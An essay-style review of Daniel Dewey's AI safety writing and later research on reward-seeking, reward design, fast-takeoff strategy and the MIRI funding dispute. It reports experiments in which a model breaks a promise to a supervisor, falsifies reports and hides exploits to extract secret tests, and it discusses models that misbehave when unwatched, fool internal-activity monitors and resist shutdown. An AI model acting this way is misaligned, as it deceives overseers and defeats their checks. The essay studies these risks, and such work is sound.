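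Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the proportion of runs in which it did so.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
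| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times higher in the first condition than in the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. But it mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

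These results count against Loosemore's first objection. In one run, which Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the leadership's view that any broken commitment was a failure, followed by the inference that the grader ran unit tests. The checkpoint then made the promise and broke it. Its reasoning had therefore included what its developers wanted, or at least what they wanted according to the documents.

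The results also show that reward can become something a trained model aims at, although this varies widely between models. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but similar training raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models differ in too many ways for this failure to show what causes reward-seeking, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it.

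A reward-seeking model also does not necessarily tamper. Højmark and colleagues measured whether beliefs about the grader change behaviour, and a model could pass every test honestly because it expects the grader to reward honesty. It could care about the grader's verdict as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues also describe cases closer to tampering. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests.

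### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation with a toy model. Suppose an AI trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind gets practice only there, while the habit of working out what the grader checks gets practice on all 100. If the habit helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the tricks do, more varied training makes the AI more likely to rely on the habit instead of the tricks. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training must be for this to happen.

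These are strong assumptions, and the post calls some of them unrealistic. One commenter suggested that a drive specific to one kind of task might make the best strategies for that task easier to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that doesn't require extra reasoning about means to ends, but that several related goals are plausible for the same reason.

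*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a more basic part of the explanation using the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.6. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises from 50% to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. This requires only a correlation between the trait and reward, so thinking about the grader can spread without improving the score if it tends to occur alongside something that does.

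The experiment trained a language model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked three features of its internal activity. At the start, one was positively correlated with reward, one negatively, and one hardly at all. A feature's initial correlation indicated which way selection would move it, but the size and course of the change differed between features. These results don't show that reward-seeking in particular will spread, since that depends on how thinking about the grader correlates with reward in a given training run.

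Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a broader framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested the framework on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If that is right, generality makes reward design harder even if an agent discovers no new exploits, because the varied training that makes a system general also gives it more reason to model its grader.

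Dewey's principle does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because a bad reward still trains bad habits, as it did with the boat, even if the model never represents reward. But the tampering example assumes an agent that plans for reward, so it does depend on the outcome.

Reward-seeking also limits what better rewards can achieve. Developers usually fix a faulty reward by adding training cases where it gives the wrong result and correcting the scores. A reward-seeker that predicts the corrected scores will do well on those cases too, so the corrections don't penalize reward-seeking.

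### A field of reward function design

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called for reward design to become a field of its own, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He expects AI research to return to reinforcement-learning agents like those that mastered Go in the 2010s, and he studies systems that would learn roughly as the human brain does. This comparison assumes that the brain works by reinforcement learning. In the discussion under the piece, he conceded that this is "definitely controversial" among neuroscientists, partly because they define the term differently.

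Byrnes worries most about what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on a system's visible actions and their results. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that such rewards would lead a brain-like AI to act cooperative while secretly looking for chances to misbehave, and he rejects eight counterarguments. For example, if a robot loses reward whenever a camera records it breaking a plate, it could learn either to avoid breaking plates or to avoid breaking them on camera, and only the second would let it save time when nobody is watching.

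The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the system is thinking. Developers can already detect some of a model's thinking. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the model never mentioned grading. But if developers used such a monitor to set the reward, training would favour any change that improved the monitor's readings, including a shift to thoughts it could not detect.

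## Strategy for a fast takeoff, research priorities and grantmaking

Dewey's papers on values and rewards were about making one machine safe. By 2014 he was also asking what people could do about machines built by others, some of whom would be less careful.

### An accident in four steps

In his slides for a talk in May 2014, Dewey described how an intelligence explosion could end in catastrophe without anyone intending it.

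1. Someone builds a system that is extremely good at inference and planning.
2. Someone misuses it by accident.
3. The system pursues subgoals that help with almost any task, such as improving itself, acquiring resources and protecting itself. Dewey called these convergent instrumental goals.
4. The subgoals have global side effects, as the system spreads its infrastructure and neutralises threats.

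Suppose a company asks such a system to find as many prime numbers as it can, and forgets to set a limit. More computers would find more primes, and anyone who switched them off would end the search. The system therefore has a reason to cover the land with data centres and stop people from interfering, even without any hostility towards them. The argument assumes a system that plans towards an open-ended goal. If the company asked for a thousand primes and the system reliably stopped there, steps 3 and 4 would be much less likely.

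Dewey added that an accident of this kind becomes likely over many uses. He considered three possible complete solutions: safety engineering that makes each use acceptably safe, regulation of some kinds of AI, and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance or a controlled explosion guided by humane values. But he thought planning and carrying out a complete solution was "probably too hard" because people knew too little.

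Dewey proposed helping whoever would eventually face the problem by improving their understanding of the risks, their ability to coordinate, and the technical safety knowledge available to them. He thought science could supply most of this, and he listed questions for each stage of the problem: which resources limit self-improvement, whether designers can keep a system's instrumental goals from having global effects, and how reliably people could predict an intelligence explosion or contain one at an early stage.

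Dewey took climate science as his precedent, where part-time academic work mattered a great deal early on and very simple models stayed useful. The history supports his view. Svante Arrhenius estimated by hand in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and Guy Callendar, a steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, argued in 1938 that the warming had begun. Governments did not adopt the UN climate convention until 1992. Dewey accepted that the process might take tens to hundreds of years. The comparison is weaker on this point, because climate researchers could measure rising temperatures while they argued, whereas a fast takeoff would leave little time between the first clear evidence and the outcome.

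### The decay model

Dewey (2015) made his point about repeated use the premise of *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, a chapter in the collection *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposes that at some point each AI project will carry some risk of existential catastrophe. Humanity's chance of survival would then decay exponentially until something ended the risk period.

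If every project carries the same independent risk r, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table's starting risk of 2% is an illustration, not Dewey's estimate.

| Projects so far | Survival if the risk stays at 2% | Survival if each project's risk is 10% lower than the last one's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 88% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

If each project carries the same risk, making projects safer only delays the decline in the odds of survival. If developers halved the risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of surviving 100 projects would be 37%, about the same as the chance of surviving 50 projects at 2%. This is a good reason to look for ways to end the risk period.

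If the risk keeps falling by a tenth, however, the individual risks never add up to more than 20%, and survival levels off near 82%. Dewey's conclusion therefore depends on the risk not falling quickly. The risk might fall as safety knowledge accumulates, or rise because later systems will be more capable and cheaper computing will let less careful groups start projects.

The formula also treats the projects as independent. Suppose instead that the control problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case no project is dangerous, or hard, in which case each project carries a 4% risk. The average risk per project is still 2% at the start, but the chance of surviving 100 projects is 51% rather than 13%. Most of the uncertainty is then about how hard the problem is, which research could help settle before anyone runs the projects.

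### Four ways to end the risk period

Dewey thought that an effective strategy would have to cope with three difficulties. Governments may nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects. Solving some form of the control problem takes more work than building AI alone, and many projects will be unable or unwilling to do this extra work. A strategy could also use the abilities of powerful AI, or the power of governments and their motivation to reduce the risk.

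He found four classes of strategy that could plausibly succeed. The assessments here apply his three difficulties to each of them.

*International coordination* means that governments jointly restrict or supervise dangerous projects. It can start before anyone has solved the control problem, but some projects may refuse to comply. In the constant-risk illustration, an agreement that stopped 90 of 100 projects would raise the chance of survival from 13% to 82%, but that chance would keep falling with each additional project that escaped the agreement.

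A *sovereign AI*, in Bostrom's sense, has an open-ended mandate to act in the world on its own judgement in pursuit of broad goals. It could prevent dangerous projects itself, including those run by governments. This approach requires the most complete solution to the control problem, because the AI's makers might be unable to correct a mistake later. A government that found out about the project early could also seize it.

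In an *AI-empowered project*, people stay in charge and use AI to gain enough of an advantage to stop dangerous work elsewhere. They might use it to detect secret training runs. The control problem is easier here because the system has to be reliable only for a limited set of tasks. But the project's leaders would hold enormous power over everyone else, and nothing in the strategy ensures that they would use it well.

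The last class, *other decisive technological advantage*, relies on a technology other than AI, perhaps molecular manufacturing or the emulation of human brains. Its owners could stop dangerous AI projects without first solving the control problem. But the technology would have to arrive before dangerous AI. Since 2015 AI has advanced much faster than either candidate, so this class now looks the least promising.

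### The same choice in 2025

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Dewey worked there before coming to Oxford.

In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, then halt it until researchers can justify continuing. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In *Light-Touch*, private development continues with little regulation. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, countries hold back one another's projects by threatening to disrupt them. The table shows Barnett and Scher's risk ratings beside the closest of Dewey's classes.

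| Scenario | Nearest class in Dewey's chapter | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | International coordination | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | AI-empowered project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | None | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | None | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Light-Touch has no counterpart because under it the risk period continues. Threat of Sabotage would slow the projects without ending the danger, and it requires each project to be secure enough to keep its work from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. A US National Project also matches an AI-empowered project only loosely, since the national project might end by building a sovereign AI.

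Dewey treated all four of his classes as plausible. Barnett and Scher favour the halt and consider the risk in every other scenario unacceptable. Their ratings are judgements based partly on the view that near-term superintelligence would escape control by default. But they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. Research on the control problem might take decades, and the halt would have to last until it succeeded.

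Barnett and Scher acknowledged in 2025 that there might not yet be consensus on the need to halt AI development. They wanted countries to prepare international agreements and build the means to stop it, so that both would be ready if the political will appeared.

### Setting research agendas

The Global Priorities Project published Dewey's *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* in October 2015. He wrote it to help students enter the field. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explained the purpose of each area.

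- Technical foresight works out what properties superintelligent machines might have, so that people can understand the risks and explain them. The four-step accident is an example.
- Strategy asks how society can best reduce the risk, as his chapter on fast takeoff did. It also indicates which technical questions matter most.
- System design develops the technical means that a strategy needs, such as a reliable superintelligence or a way to contain one. Dewey thought it could be especially valuable if superintelligence came surprisingly early.

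In a passage reprinted in *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015), Dewey called superintelligence "quite unlikely" within the next few decades, but said he would be surprised if nobody ever achieved it. He also set aside the risk that oppressive governments would use such systems for violence, which he considered worth studying but fairly separate from the control problem.

Dewey wrote the agenda with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark for AI researchers in general, and over 8,000 people signed the open letter based on it. The agenda covers employment, law and autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence. It groups the technical work under four headings, which are much the same for present systems and for far more capable ones.

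- *Verification* is proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- *Validity* is making sure that a system which meets them has no unwanted effects.
- *Security* is preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- *Control* is keeping the ability to correct a system after it has started running.

An example from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig shows why verification isn't enough. A robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Its makers could prove that it meets this requirement perfectly, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can show that a requirement captures what people want unless someone has already stated what they want in formal terms.

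Machines that redesign themselves make verification harder too. Ideally, each version would prove that its successor was safe before handing over. But a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from proving in the obvious way that a similar system is sound. Russell and colleagues left open whether researchers could get around this. For the long term, they also recommended work on learning values, agents that manipulate their reward, and "corrigible" systems, which don't resist being switched off or changed.

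To justify long-term research, Dewey and his coauthors compared it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is improbable. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The insurance argument supports a modest investment but doesn't determine which research to fund. Making those funding decisions became Dewey's job at Open Philanthropy.

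### Misalignment and strategic risks

In his 2017 talk, Dewey put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 at more than 10%. He meant AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the figure does not strictly contradict his 2015 forecast, but it did shift his priorities towards work that would be useful if very general AI arrived within about 20 years.

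Dewey divided the dangers into two kinds. *Misalignment risks* arise if people cannot make influential AI systems reliably pursue what their operators intend. *Strategic risks* come from how governments, companies and other powerful groups react to the prospect of such systems. These groups might race each other, start a conflict to stop a rival from getting ahead, or use AI to take resources and rights from others. Racing also makes accidents more likely, because it takes time and money away from safety. Dewey thought that effective altruists had paid too little attention to strategic risks, including some he had set aside in 2015.

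Dewey planned to address both through field building, helping to create communities of full-time experts before anyone needed them. A funder can't rerun history to find out which grant improved the long-term future, but it can measure whether a field is growing. Dewey admitted that growth might be the wrong target.

University machine-learning departments already had people who could work on misalignment. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and it planned fellowships for doctoral students. The research priorities were getting systems to learn goals from people and to behave reliably in situations unlike their training. Strategy was harder to fund because it required knowledge of geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and Dewey said Open Philanthropy did not know where to find people who had all three.

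When an audience member asked about slowing AI down, he answered that funders had no good way to do it, given the money and pressure behind AI development. He also thought much safety research needed fairly capable systems to work on. His position was very different from the halt that Barnett and Scher want, although he allowed that a concerted effort by a much larger community might achieve it.

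Dewey had high hopes for Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI, which has since become one of the most disputed parts of Open Philanthropy's record. Critics in the discussion under Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) argued that the alignment community had set out to advance safety faster than AI's capabilities and had done the reverse. One reply was that capabilities were always going to be easier to advance, and that nobody had shown a feasible way to get a much better ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed without the grant, so the partnership is a clear example of the feedback problem Dewey described.

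### The dispute over MIRI's research

Dewey also had to decide how much to support MIRI, his former employer. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) assessed MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. One topic was logical uncertainty, such as how confident a machine should be that the billionth digit of π is a 7 before it calculates that digit. Another was how an agent can trust a more powerful successor whose reasoning it can't simulate.

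As Dewey understood the argument for this work, people may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is running. If its designers lack a satisfactory account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. He agreed that some mistakes would be catastrophic and that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, but he had three doubts about MIRI's solution.

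He knew of no case in which a complete formal description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought there was roughly a 25% chance that such descriptions would apply to early advanced AI. Few AI researchers supported the work, and outside reviews of five MIRI papers had been discouraging. He was about 75% confident that it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, as Paul Christiano had proposed.

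Dewey estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to 10% after allowing for other research. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of the work, because few other funders would, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, replied that AIXI was a poor test of basic theory because it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used. He preferred the examples of Turing, Shannon and Bayes. He also denied that MIRI expected every flaw to cause a catastrophe, and said a serious flaw would most probably produce a system that didn't work or was so obviously misaligned that nobody would deploy it. He worried about an early design choice that would make alignment very difficult later. He compared it to how the C programming language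 marks the end of a piece of text, a small decision from the 1970s that still causes security holes.

Another commenter questioned whether the theory had to be complete. If two cash machines read a balance of £100 at the same moment and each pays out £100, the bank loses money. Programmers use a special logic to state rules that prevent such clashes, even though it doesn't cover a program's screen layout or memory use. MIRI's theory might likewise cover one part of an AI's design. This answers the demand for completeness well, but it doesn't provide the working example Dewey had looked for. He suggested trying the theory on AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that has to judge positions without calculating every continuation.

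One commenter suspected that Christiano's alternative looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that it was concrete enough to criticise in code, and that many of its problems would also arise for MIRI. Dewey accepted that the objection had some merit, but he still found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid. The same critic pointed out that all four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's MIRI grant, including Christiano, had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Two of them also worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy was funding. This makes the advisers' verdict weaker as independent evidence, but it doesn't undermine Dewey's own reasons.

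Part of the disagreement came from uncertainty about what the theory was meant to achieve. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguished four possible aims: producing useful insights, making researchers less confused about agency, enabling them to build one safe AI from the ground up, and letting them predict the behaviour of any AI. Dewey's doubt about applying formal descriptions to real systems counts most against the last two. Soares's examples fit the second, since Turing's work clarified what computation is long before anyone used it to make a particular computer reliable.

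Dewey had thought that if advanced AI came soon, developers would probably build it by training large neural networks, and they later did. In the discussion under Ngo's retrospective, one early contributor to MIRI's line of research called it an "extremely fun" field with little connection to the AI systems now in development. A defender of the research replied that before Newton, physics must also have seemed too complicated for a law as simple as F = ma.
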